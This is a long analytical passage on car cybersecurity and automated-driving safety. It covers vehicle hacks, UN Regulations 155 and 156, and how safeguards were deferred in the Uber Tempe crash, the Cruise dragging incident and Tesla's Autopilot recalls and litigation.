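More recent research has moved towards targets outside the car. In January 2025, the researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah described a flaw in a Subaru employee website that had let them locate, unlock and start customers' cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. They relied on an account with wide powers and a weak check on who was using it, not on a flaw in the car itself. They did not claim any control over brakes or steering, and Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of their report.

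Attacks on the car itself continue. In April 2025 the security firm PCAutomotive presented a remote attack on a 2020 Nissan Leaf that reportedly included turning the steering wheel while the car was moving.

Remote support for driverless cars adds another route for tampering. A server that passes a remote assistant's advice to a robotaxi becomes a target, and one that passes on driving commands is a much more attractive target. The rules for remote operation are unfinished. The UN group on cyber security considered proposals on the remote operation of automated driving systems in spring 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

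An attacker can mislead an autopilot by altering road signs, without tampering with the car's electronics. Stickers or a printed image can make a neural network misread a stop sign or detect one that is not there. Signature checks do not prevent this, because the camera accurately records a misleading object. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested how well academic attacks of this kind work on commercially available cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, but most did much worse than earlier laboratory results had suggested.

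The researchers traced much of the difference to memory. Many commercial systems remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. This makes it harder to hide a stop sign, because an attacker has to fool the camera from the first moment the sign is readable, but easier to fake one, because a false sign may need to fool the camera only briefly. A car can also compare the camera's reading with a stored map, although the map may be wrong at new roadworks.

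### What UN Regulations 155 and 156 require

*UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) makes security a condition of type approval and sets requirements for both the company and the car. The company needs a certified cyber security management system, which is a set of written processes and responsibilities that apply from design until the last car of the type leaves the road. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the company must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work.

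For each type of car, the authority checks documents on the risk assessment, the protections, the maker's own tests and its suppliers. It then tests a vehicle to see whether the documented protections are in place. The tests cover a sample of the risks, mainly those the assessment rated as high, and the authority may run them together with the maker. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) separates the company audit from the vehicle assessment, and the British agency also interviews staff.

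An annex lists around 70 threats and the protections against them, including most of the layers above. Some protections are worded more firmly than others. A car "shall" verify the authenticity of messages it receives and makers "shall" use secure update procedures, but makers "should" consider detecting malicious messages on the internal network. The list does not include altered road signs, although makers must also assess any other relevant risk.

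UN Regulation 156 covers software updates and entered into force in January 2021. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), the maker must record every update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it affects anything an authority has approved, and confirmation that it passed its tests. Makers must also tell users what an update changes and prevent driving during an update if driving would be unsafe.

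These records matter for override. For example, an update that raised the force a driver needs to override lane keeping from 40 to 60 newtons would break the 50-newton limit in Regulation 79, so the maker could not treat it as routine. Cars also carry an identification number for approved software, which lets an inspector see which approved version a car has. UL gives the example of a number for steering that starts with "RX79".

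The Vehicle Certification Agency gives these dates for cars, vans, lorries and buses in the European Union.

| Vehicles | Regulation 155 | Regulation 156 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly approved types | 6 July 2022 | 6 July 2022 if the maker updates approved features after registration, otherwise 7 July 2024 |
| New vehicles of existing types | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026, if the maker makes such updates |

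Regulation 155 has applied to new vehicle types in Great Britain only since 1 June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance* by the security company VicOne.

### Cars that were not worth re-engineering

The July 2024 deadline forced makers to decide whether to add security to cars designed years earlier, and several chose not to. *Volkswagen and Porsche are killing old models* (Hogg, 2024) reports that Volkswagen dropped the Transporter T6.1 van and the Up, a small car launched twelve years before, because adapting them would have cost too much. Porsche withdrew the petrol Macan and most petrol versions of the 718. It said compliance would take too much time and money because it would have to redevelop the electrical architecture (BusinessLIVE, 2024). Tagliavini, an analyst at S&P Global, also links the Macan's withdrawal to Regulation 155.

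Porsche had sold 20,117 Macans in Europe in 2023 when Autocar published *Porsche Macan to stay in UK as EU sales end*. The article gives the maximum fine as €30,000 per vehicle, so selling that many cars in breach of the rule could have cost about €600 million.

Regulation 155 also gave older designs some leeway. If a listed protection was not technically feasible in a type first approved before July 2024, the maker could use another suitable one. The companies still withdrew the cars, which suggests that network separation or message authentication is very hard to add to an existing design, since it can require new controllers and wiring. But the withdrawals do not show how much the work would have cost, because these models were near the end of their time on sale, and a maker would spend far less on a car with two years of sales left than on one with ten.

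Porsche kept making the petrol Macan for markets outside the EU, including Britain. It evidently considered the car fit to sell where no rule required the protections, so it withdrew the car from the EU because of the deadline rather than because it had changed its view of the danger. The withdrawal did not make the Macans already on European roads any safer.

### The American approach

The United States has no equivalent of Regulation 155. NHTSA's 2022 *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* recommends layered protection, a process for handling reported flaws and the use of ISO/SAE 21434, but it is voluntary. The agency can press for a recall when a flaw amounts to a safety defect, as it did with the Jeep, but by then the cars are on the road.

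The United States does have a binding rule about suppliers. In January 2025, the Department of Commerce banned certain technology from companies linked to China or Russia in connected passenger vehicles. The ban covers communications software and software for automated driving systems at Level 3 and above from model year 2027, and communications hardware from model year 2030. It is meant to stop foreign governments from using suppliers to spy on drivers or disable cars.

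That concern is reasonable, because a supplier who signs the software can pass every check described above. But the rule does not cover how well the software is built. It would not have applied to the Jeep's radio, which came from an American supplier, Harman, and had a port left open by mistake. The part on automated driving also excludes Level 2 driver-assistance software, although far more cars have it than have automated driving.

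### Does Regulation 155 certify the paperwork or the car?

Critics often complain that Regulation 155 certifies processes more than products, and the text supports this to a fair degree. It requires "appropriate" and "proportionate" measures without specifying how long an attack must take or how many attempts a gateway must withstand. The maker writes the risk assessment, and the authority mostly tests the risks that the maker rated as high, so it is least likely to test those the maker underestimated.

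A fixed test would also have a weakness, because attackers can read the rules and a car approved in 2022 has to withstand the methods of 2032. The regulation requires more than paperwork, since an authority must refuse approval if the maker has not protected the car against the risks it identified. The Macan and the Up show that manufacturers took the requirements for the vehicle seriously.

The Jeep case is a useful test of the complaint because the process for finding flaws worked. An outside firm discovered the open port in January 2014, and a product test might also have found it. The failure was in how the company handled the flaw over the next 18 months, which only a rule about processes can address. Regulation 155 would have required continual monitoring, a yearly report and a repair "within a reasonable timeframe". But it does not define "reasonable", and Fiat Chrysler maintained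 that it had told NHTSA about the flaw "in a reasonable and timely manner". A fixed deadline for serious flaws, and tests by outsiders who choose their own targets, would answer most of the complaint while keeping the audits.

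## What safeguards were missing in the Uber and Cruise crashes?

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a woman whom another driver had just knocked into its path. Investigators obtained sensor logs and internal records from both companies, so we can judge with more confidence than in most crashes whether safeguards were put off.

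Four questions apply to each missing safeguard: whether the company knew of it, whether the company could have used it at the time, who decided against it, and whether documents show schedule pressure or observers only infer it. The first two determine whether the company deferred the safeguard, and the last two help explain why.

### Tempe: from detection to impact

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with a driving system it was developing towards Level 4. An employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The car approached at about 72 km/h (45 mph), the speed limit. The table is based on the log in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

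| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Car's response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
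| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | One-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Alarm, and plan for a gentle slowdown |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software kept predicting the wrong path for her. It based each prediction on an object's previous positions and on a typical goal for its class. A vehicle, for example, was expected to follow its lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It couldn't work out a direction of travel from a single position, so after most changes it treated her as stationary. When a class lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would move along the next lane with the traffic.

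NTSB explains the misclassification differently in two passages. The first says the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. The second says the software could identify pedestrians but did not account for jaywalking. The second explanation fits the design better, because the software had a method for predicting the path of pedestrians away from crosswalks from their observed speed. The software never applied this method to Herzberg because it required a steady classification as a pedestrian.

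The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact and began a one-second pause, which Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms. The pause gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, although no alarm alerted her. After the pause, the software could brake hard only if braking at 7 metres per second squared would prevent the collision. Uber had ruled out hard braking that would only reduce the force of an impact.

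Removing the pause alone would have reduced the speed of the impact but not prevented it. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Stopping at 7 metres per second squared takes 19.3² ÷ (2 × 7), or 27 metres. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second. Under that limit, the car would still have hit her at roughly 50 km/h, compared with the actual 63 km/h. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been about 35 km/h. The more serious error came in the preceding four seconds, when the software detected her but predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

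Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object and accounted for jaywalking. This version recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The simulation was Uber's own, but the result is plausible because 88 metres is about three times the distance the car needed to stop.

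### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Both worked when a person drove the car but switched off when Uber's system took over. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake controller could not assign priority if both systems sent it commands. Uber also said that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver, according to Streetsblog USA.

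Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. These results look slightly generous because the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the function was meant to work only up to 43 mph, while the car was doing nearly 44. According to the NTSB, the function could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist, so the car would still have been doing 14 to 16 mph. However, when the British firm Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course with the same car model at the same speed, the car either missed the dummy or hit it much more slowly.

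Uber had real technical reasons for turning off Volvo's functions, but it solved both problems within nine months. It moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority. When testing resumed in December 2018, Volvo's functions stayed on. Because this work took time, Uber could not simply have switched them back on that March. But NTSB's account gives no reason why Uber could not have done the work before testing on public roads.

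### One operator instead of two

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the note-taking and gave both jobs to the driver. It told investigators that this allowed it to run more test cars. After the crash, a spokesman said the second person had been there to collect data, not for safety. Even if that was true, a colleague in the passenger seat would have noticed a driver watching television. Some employees reportedly warned managers that working alone would make it harder to stay alert. Other developers, including Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

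Records from the streaming service show that the operator's account was playing a television show throughout the trip. Camera footage shows her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds on the same section of road during an earlier lap. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

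Uber had reason to expect operators to use their phones, because it caught 18 of them breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Better discipline would not have been enough, since even motivated people struggle to watch for rare failures. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that chimes when the operator looks away for several seconds and reports it to a supervisor.

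Uber's Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager solely responsible for the risks of road testing. That duty fell to the head of operations, who had other responsibilities and lacked experience in safety management. The braking pause and the loss of Volvo's emergency braking both made the car more dependent on its operator, and Uber then removed the colleague who might have kept her attentive. These choices were more dangerous together than separately, and a safety manager could have assessed their combined risk.

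### The legal outcome, and what Uber changed

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It said Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight contributed, as did Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal blame. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Another prosecutor's office charged the operator with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The decision not to charge Uber does not mean its design was sound, because a company can take poor precautions without committing a provable crime.

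Uber resumed testing with two people in each car, at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It also created an independent safety department and let any employee ask for testing to stop. It expected to have a complete safety management system by 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer of driverless vehicles.

### San Francisco: why the car moved again

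The Cruise car had nobody at the wheel. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told officials. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities regulator, but much of Exponent's technical detail was blacked out.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing against the pedestrian signal stopped in the path of a Nissan, which hit her and threw her into the next lane. She landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit her at about 30 km/h. Cruise says this second collision was unavoidable, while Exponent says only that it may have been. A driver typically needs 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, plus just over a second to stop from that speed, but the Cruise car hit her only 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. It started braking 0.25 seconds before contact. Earlier braking might have reduced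 her injuries, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

The car stopped within two seconds of hitting her, then drove on, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not continued without finding out what had happened.

Cruise's software chose its minimal risk manoeuvre, either stopping at once or pulling over out of traffic, based on the estimated severity of the collision and which side of the car was hit. In this case, the software had the woman's position wrong and registered a side impact, so it chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and should have stayed there, but the lane edge was wrong in its map, so the software rejected the car's position as a place to stop.

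The car stopped again only because the woman's body resisted one rear wheel, making it turn at a different rate from the others. The software treated the difference as a fault that required an immediate stop. Without that fault, the car could have kept driving for up to 100 feet (30 metres) or a full block while it searched for a place to stop. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them.

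The next morning, a Cruise manager prepared to tell NHTSA instead that remote assistance had classed the crash as a minor collision, after which the design allowed the car to pull over. Exponent's account is more convincing because it draws on the car's logs, and because the car moved off within about two seconds of stopping, which left a remote worker little time to judge the scene.

Cruise's mistake was to let the car move after it hit a person, without confirming where that person was. A rule to stay still after a collision, like the one in the draft UN rules, would not have required the car to locate the impact correctly.

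### What Cruise knew and what it disclosed

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. A manager posted a message at 3:45 a.m. saying the car had moved after the collision, apparently with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had received this information before Cruise briefed regulators later that day.

Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging in their first meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA or California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). They planned to play a 45-second video that showed it and wait for questions. Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning to Roads* (2024) reports that connection problems interfered with the video in these meetings, and that two people familiar with the footage said the dragging was easy to miss. But the staff had not overlooked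 it, since notes from their preparation for the NHTSA meeting show that a Cruise lawyer considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue". NHTSA received the full video within hours.

Cruise was less open with the press. It showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging, and its spokespeople kept saying the car had stopped immediately after the impact, hours after senior managers knew this was wrong.

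Accounts differ on what the DMV saw on 3 October. The department says the video ended before the car moved again, Cruise's employees say they played all of it, and a forensic review could not determine which version they used. In its report, the law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead them. That finding deserves some caution, because Cruise and its owner, General Motors, were the firm's clients and it did not interview the regulators. Press summaries of the report are not always more reliable. Luu, a commentator who read five articles about it, suspected that four were by people who had not read it.

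In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report on the crash to influence an investigation. The admission makes a mere communication failure a less plausible explanation, at least for the written reports, which left out the dragging.

### Keeping the fleet on the road

On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the cars until they had a rapid fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it. They considered the evidence too thin to justify a shutdown given the fleet's overall record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". By Cruise's count, it was the first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles.

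That record was relevant, but it mostly showed how rarely a Cruise car hit somebody and gave little evidence of what the car would do after a collision. The Nissan's role was unusual, but other cars with the same software could also have misjudged an impact and moved with a person underneath.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, the day General Motors reported its quarterly results (Fortune, 2024). Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars for a software change that would keep them still after a similar crash. Cruise estimated that without the change, such a crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, a few more weeks of driving would probably have hurt nobody, which partly supports Vogt and West. But they did not have that estimate on 3 October, and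 the recall did not come until about five weeks later.

By January 2024 the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating Cruise, according to Smart Cities Dive. Cruise eventually paid a $112,500 settlement to California's utilities regulator, a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. All three payments concerned Cruise's disclosures rather than the design of the pull-over.

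General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. Cruise had lost its California permit and Vogt had resigned because of the crash, but the crash was probably not the only reason for GM's decision.

### The four questions applied

| Missing safeguard | Did the company know of it? | Could the company have used it? | Who decided against it? | Is schedule pressure documented? |
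|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber: Volvo's emergency braking | Yes | Yes, after several months of work | Uber, with Volvo's cooperation | No |
| Uber: second operator | Yes, Uber had used one | Yes | Uber; NTSB names no individual | Partly; Uber wanted more cars on the road |
| Uber: live monitoring of the operator | Probably; Uber knew operators used phones | Probably; Uber added it within nine months | No recorded decision | No |
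| Cruise: staying still after hitting a person | Unclear | Probably; the software already had an emergency stop | Unclear | No, only inferred |
| Cruise: grounding the fleet after the crash | Yes, staff raised it | Yes | Vogt and West | No, only inferred |

Removing the second operator is the clearest case of deferral, because Uber had this safeguard, gave it up and kept testing. Disabling Volvo's emergency braking is also a strong case, since Uber knew what it was switching off, though restoring it took substantial engineering work. The Cruise pull-over looks more like a design error, because the software had an emergency stop that failed to activate. Keeping the Cruise fleet running was deferral, because by then Vogt and West knew about the dragging and could have parked the cars.

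The evidence of schedule pressure is weaker. Uber's wish to run more test cars is documented, but that does not establish a deadline. Press reports after the crash described a goal of launching a driverless service by the end of 2018 and an approaching visit from the chief executive. Both make pressure plausible, but the NTSB did not connect either one to the removal of a safeguard.

At Cruise, the documents mostly show pressure over publicity. Executives wrote that they were "under siege" from hostile headlines while the company wanted to expand in San Francisco and was exploring services in cities including Nashville and Dubai. General Motors wrote in its 2022 annual report that Cruise aimed to launch its services "as soon as possible", with safety as the "gating metric". The pressure over publicity helps explain why Cruise said so little about the dragging, but it is not evidence that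 a deadline shaped the pull-over or the decision to keep driving.

Press reports in November 2023, based on internal documents, claimed that Cruise had known its cars had trouble recognising children and large holes in the road. Cruise replied that it had the lowest tolerance for the risk of contact with children and treated their safety as its highest priority. Even if accurate, the reports would not explain the October crash. The software had identified the woman as a pedestrian before the Nissan hit her, and Exponent found that the software's later trouble classifying her did not affect how the car responded after the collision.

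## How did Tesla's safeguards change between 2015 and 2026, and why?

Unlike Uber and Cruise, which ran their own fleets, Tesla sold its autopilot to the public. In October 2015 a software update gave owners Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot combines Autosteer with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Tesla kept changing the safeguards by over-the-air update for the next eleven years while federal agencies investigated crashes, so many of its decisions can be dated.

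### Torque checks, and the crashes at Williston and Mountain View

The first version of Autopilot used the torque sensor in the steering column to check for the driver's hands on the wheel. A brief tug on the wheel was enough, and the driver might not have to tug again for minutes. In older Teslas, a driver could wedge an orange into the wheel to imitate a hand, according to InsideEVs.

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown's Model S hit the side of a lorry that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car was travelling at 119 km/h (74 mph), and neither it nor Brown braked. In the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, the sensor registered his hands for 25 seconds. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and Brown for relying too much on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for so long.

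NHTSA closed its own investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, and noted that the lorry should have been visible for at least seven seconds. By then, Tesla had tightened the check so that a driver who ignored three warnings within an hour lost Autosteer until they parked.

On 12 September 2017 the NTSB recommended that BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Tesla, Volkswagen and Volvo prevent drivers from using driver-assistance systems outside the conditions they were designed for, and find a more effective way to sense whether a driver was engaged. By February 2020, all of the companies except Tesla had replied to the NTSB.

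Walter Huang died in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. His Model X followed the wrong lane line into the triangle of paving between a motorway and an exit, accelerated, and hit a concrete barrier at about 114 km/h (71 mph). The sensor had not detected his hands on the wheel for the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him, and it criticised Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement", according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall*.

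Autopilot's error was worse at Mountain View than at Williston because it steered the car into danger, but the safeguard had the same weakness in both crashes. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, in a near repeat of the Williston crash. Tesla had told the NTSB that limiting Autopilot to suitable roads made no sense for a Level 2 system because the driver decides where to use it. That is a fair reading of the SAE levels, but it depends on the driver knowing which roads are suitable.

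### Eye tracking, rejected and then adopted

In May 2018 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Tesla engineers had proposed adding a camera to track the driver's eyes and more sensors in the steering wheel. Its unnamed sources said Musk and other executives rejected both because of the cost and because they feared the equipment would work badly or annoy drivers. Musk replied on Twitter that Tesla had rejected eye tracking because it was ineffective, not because of cost.

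Victor's test-track experiment gives Musk's reason some support, since more than a quarter of the drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. But the alternative was a torque sensor that drivers could fool with an orange. General Motors had also been selling Super Cruise, which tracks the driver's eyes with an infrared camera, since late 2017.

From 2017, Tesla fitted every Model 3 with a cabin-facing camera above the mirror. Musk said in 2019 that the camera was meant for when owners rented out their cars as robotaxis and might want to see who had damaged the seats. In May 2021, three years and eight months after the NTSB's recommendation, Tesla released an update that used the camera to detect inattentive drivers. Model S and Model X cars built before 2021 had no such camera and continued to rely on steering-wheel torque.

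Tesla seems to have deferred this safeguard, by the test set out at the start. It knew of the safeguard by early 2018, a rival was selling it, and Tesla's own cars had a cabin camera that it did not use for this purpose. How long Tesla put it off is less certain. The early cabin cameras had no infrared lamps, so they worked poorly at night, and nobody outside Tesla knows when the software was good enough to release.

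### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA opened another investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas using Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA22-002) to find out whether Autopilot was "undermining the effectiveness of the driver's supervision". By then the agency had evidence that most of the drivers had complied with Tesla's warnings, according to Lincoln Daily News.

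NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was on. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car left the road on a slippery surface | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
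| Full Self-Driving Beta was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

The first three rows total the 467 crashes that NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) treats as relevant. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. The 467 crashes reveal little about Full Self-Driving Beta, the early version of the present system, because the count excludes it.

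Investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view for 109 of the frontal crashes. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, including 19 where it would have been visible for at least ten. A car at 110 km/h covers 153 metres in five seconds and needs about 93 metres to stop when braking at 5 metres per second squared, so the driver has about two seconds to react. In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked only in the last second.

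In one of these crashes, at Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a new Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a lorry crossing the highway. The Williston crash seven years earlier had also involved a crossing lorry. An attentive driver at Warrenton would have seen the lorry in time.

Accidental overrides were a separate problem, because a push on the wheel switched off Autosteer but left cruise control running (the partial override described earlier), and the car drifted out of its lane. In 43 of the 55 cases that investigators examined in detail, the crash came less than five seconds later.

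The finding that the drivers crashed "despite fulfilling" Tesla's criteria for engagement shows, even without a crash rate, that the check could pass somebody who was not supervising the car. The crash count cannot establish whether Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it, since NHTSA did not divide the crashes by miles driven. Crashes also tend to involve inattentive drivers whatever equipment they have.

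NHTSA also compared Autopilot with rival Level 2 systems and called Tesla an industry outlier because it combined weak driver monitoring with a permissive system. When a driver steered manually, Autopilot resisted and then switched off, whereas the other tested systems paused and then resumed. The agency thought the name "Autopilot" made matters worse. Rivals used words such as "assist" and "team", which imply that the driver still has to take part.

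### The recall of two million cars

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every model it had equipped with Autosteer since 2012. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla accepted that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. The recall came six years and three months after the NTSB's recommendation of 12 September 2017.

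The fix was an over-the-air update. The table draws on NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter the agency sent Tesla five months later.

| Problem | What the update did | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers switch off Autosteer without noticing | Added a setting in which an accidental override also stops the cruise control, so the car slows | Off by default in cars already sold; drivers can change it, even while driving |
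| Drivers use Autopilot away from motorways | Made attention checks stricter near traffic lights and stop signs | Autopilot still works on these roads |
| Drivers stop watching as soon as Autopilot starts | Increased monitoring just after the start | Tesla later changed its sensitivity |
| Drivers stop watching later | Suspended Autopilot for a week after three or five forced switch-offs, depending on the camera | Acts only after repeated lapses |
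| Warnings are easy to miss | Enlarged the text and moved it higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

The change in the second row falls well short of what the NTSB asked for in 2017. Tesla says Autosteer is intended for controlled-access motorways, but drivers could still switch it on elsewhere after the recall.

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed EA22-002 and opened a query, RQ24009, into whether the recall had worked. It had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, nine of them frontal, and none with reported injuries. Its test centre also covered the cabin camera, compared cars before and after the update, and found no difference in when the warnings began. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), Tesla had also released other updates for problems that seemed related, without including them in the recall.

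The 20 crashes show only that the update did not eliminate such crashes. They happened over about four and a half months, at a rate of four to five a month. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 18 a month. The difference is not a reliable measure of the update's effect, because cars received the update gradually, some crash reports reach NHTSA late, and the agency called its count preliminary. It asked Tesla for the miles driven each week with and without the update, which would allow a proper comparison.

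Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do the least it could. The optional setting for accidental overrides supports his view, because Tesla knew that drivers were failing to notice a change in the system, yet relied on them to find the setting in a menu. The week-long suspension is harder to dismiss as minimal, because it penalizes drivers who keep ignoring warnings.

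By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the cars (98.8%) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Tesla therefore had no trouble distributing the fix, but it is still unclear whether the fix was sufficient. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to its query by December 2026.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury considered Tesla's design in a case about a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which kept the cruise control from braking while Autosteer continued to steer. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at the end of the road at about 100 km/h (62 mph) and hit a parked SUV. The impact killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured Dillon Angulo.

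The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had monitored them poorly and had led them to overestimate what it could do. Their experts pointed out that other makers used maps to restrict their systems to suitable roads. McGee testified that he had trusted the car to brake if something was in the way. Tesla replied that McGee had overridden the cruise control, was speeding and had taken his eyes off the road, and that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

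In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It awarded $129 million in compensation, of which Tesla owes about $42.6 million, and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla's total is about $243 million. The $329 million verdict reported in Accardi's *3 Million Teslas Under Investigation For Dangerous Driving Using FSD* includes McGee's share. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge reportedly refused to set the verdict aside. An appeal court could still reduce or overturn the award.

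The argument about roads seems stronger than the one about monitoring. A gaze camera with a five-second limit would have let McGee's car travel almost 140 metres before the first warning, and he might have been looking down for less time than that. A map restriction would have kept Autosteer from working on that road, so McGee would have had to steer and would have had less reason to think the car was in charge. Tesla's point about the accelerator is also sound, because automatic braking that ignored the driver's foot would create its own dangers, but it does not explain why Autosteer should keep steering when only the driver's foot controls the speed.

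### The names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". That year the state also passed a law that effectively bars Tesla from marketing its cars as fully self-driving, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. Tesla answered that it had always told customers to supervise the car, and in 2024 it added "Supervised" to the Full Self-Driving name.

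In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing had been deceptive. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The department put the penalty on hold to give Tesla time to comply, and dropped it in February 2026 after Tesla stopped using the name Autopilot in its California marketing. Tesla has gone to court to have the finding removed.

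In January 2026 Tesla also stopped including Autosteer with new cars, which left only the subscription package. The timing suggests that the California case played a part, but the change also gives Tesla more subscribers, and both explanations may be true. A name is an easy safeguard to correct, yet Tesla kept "Autopilot" for more than ten years, and for the last three it knew that a regulator considered the name misleading.

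### Open investigations of Full Self-Driving

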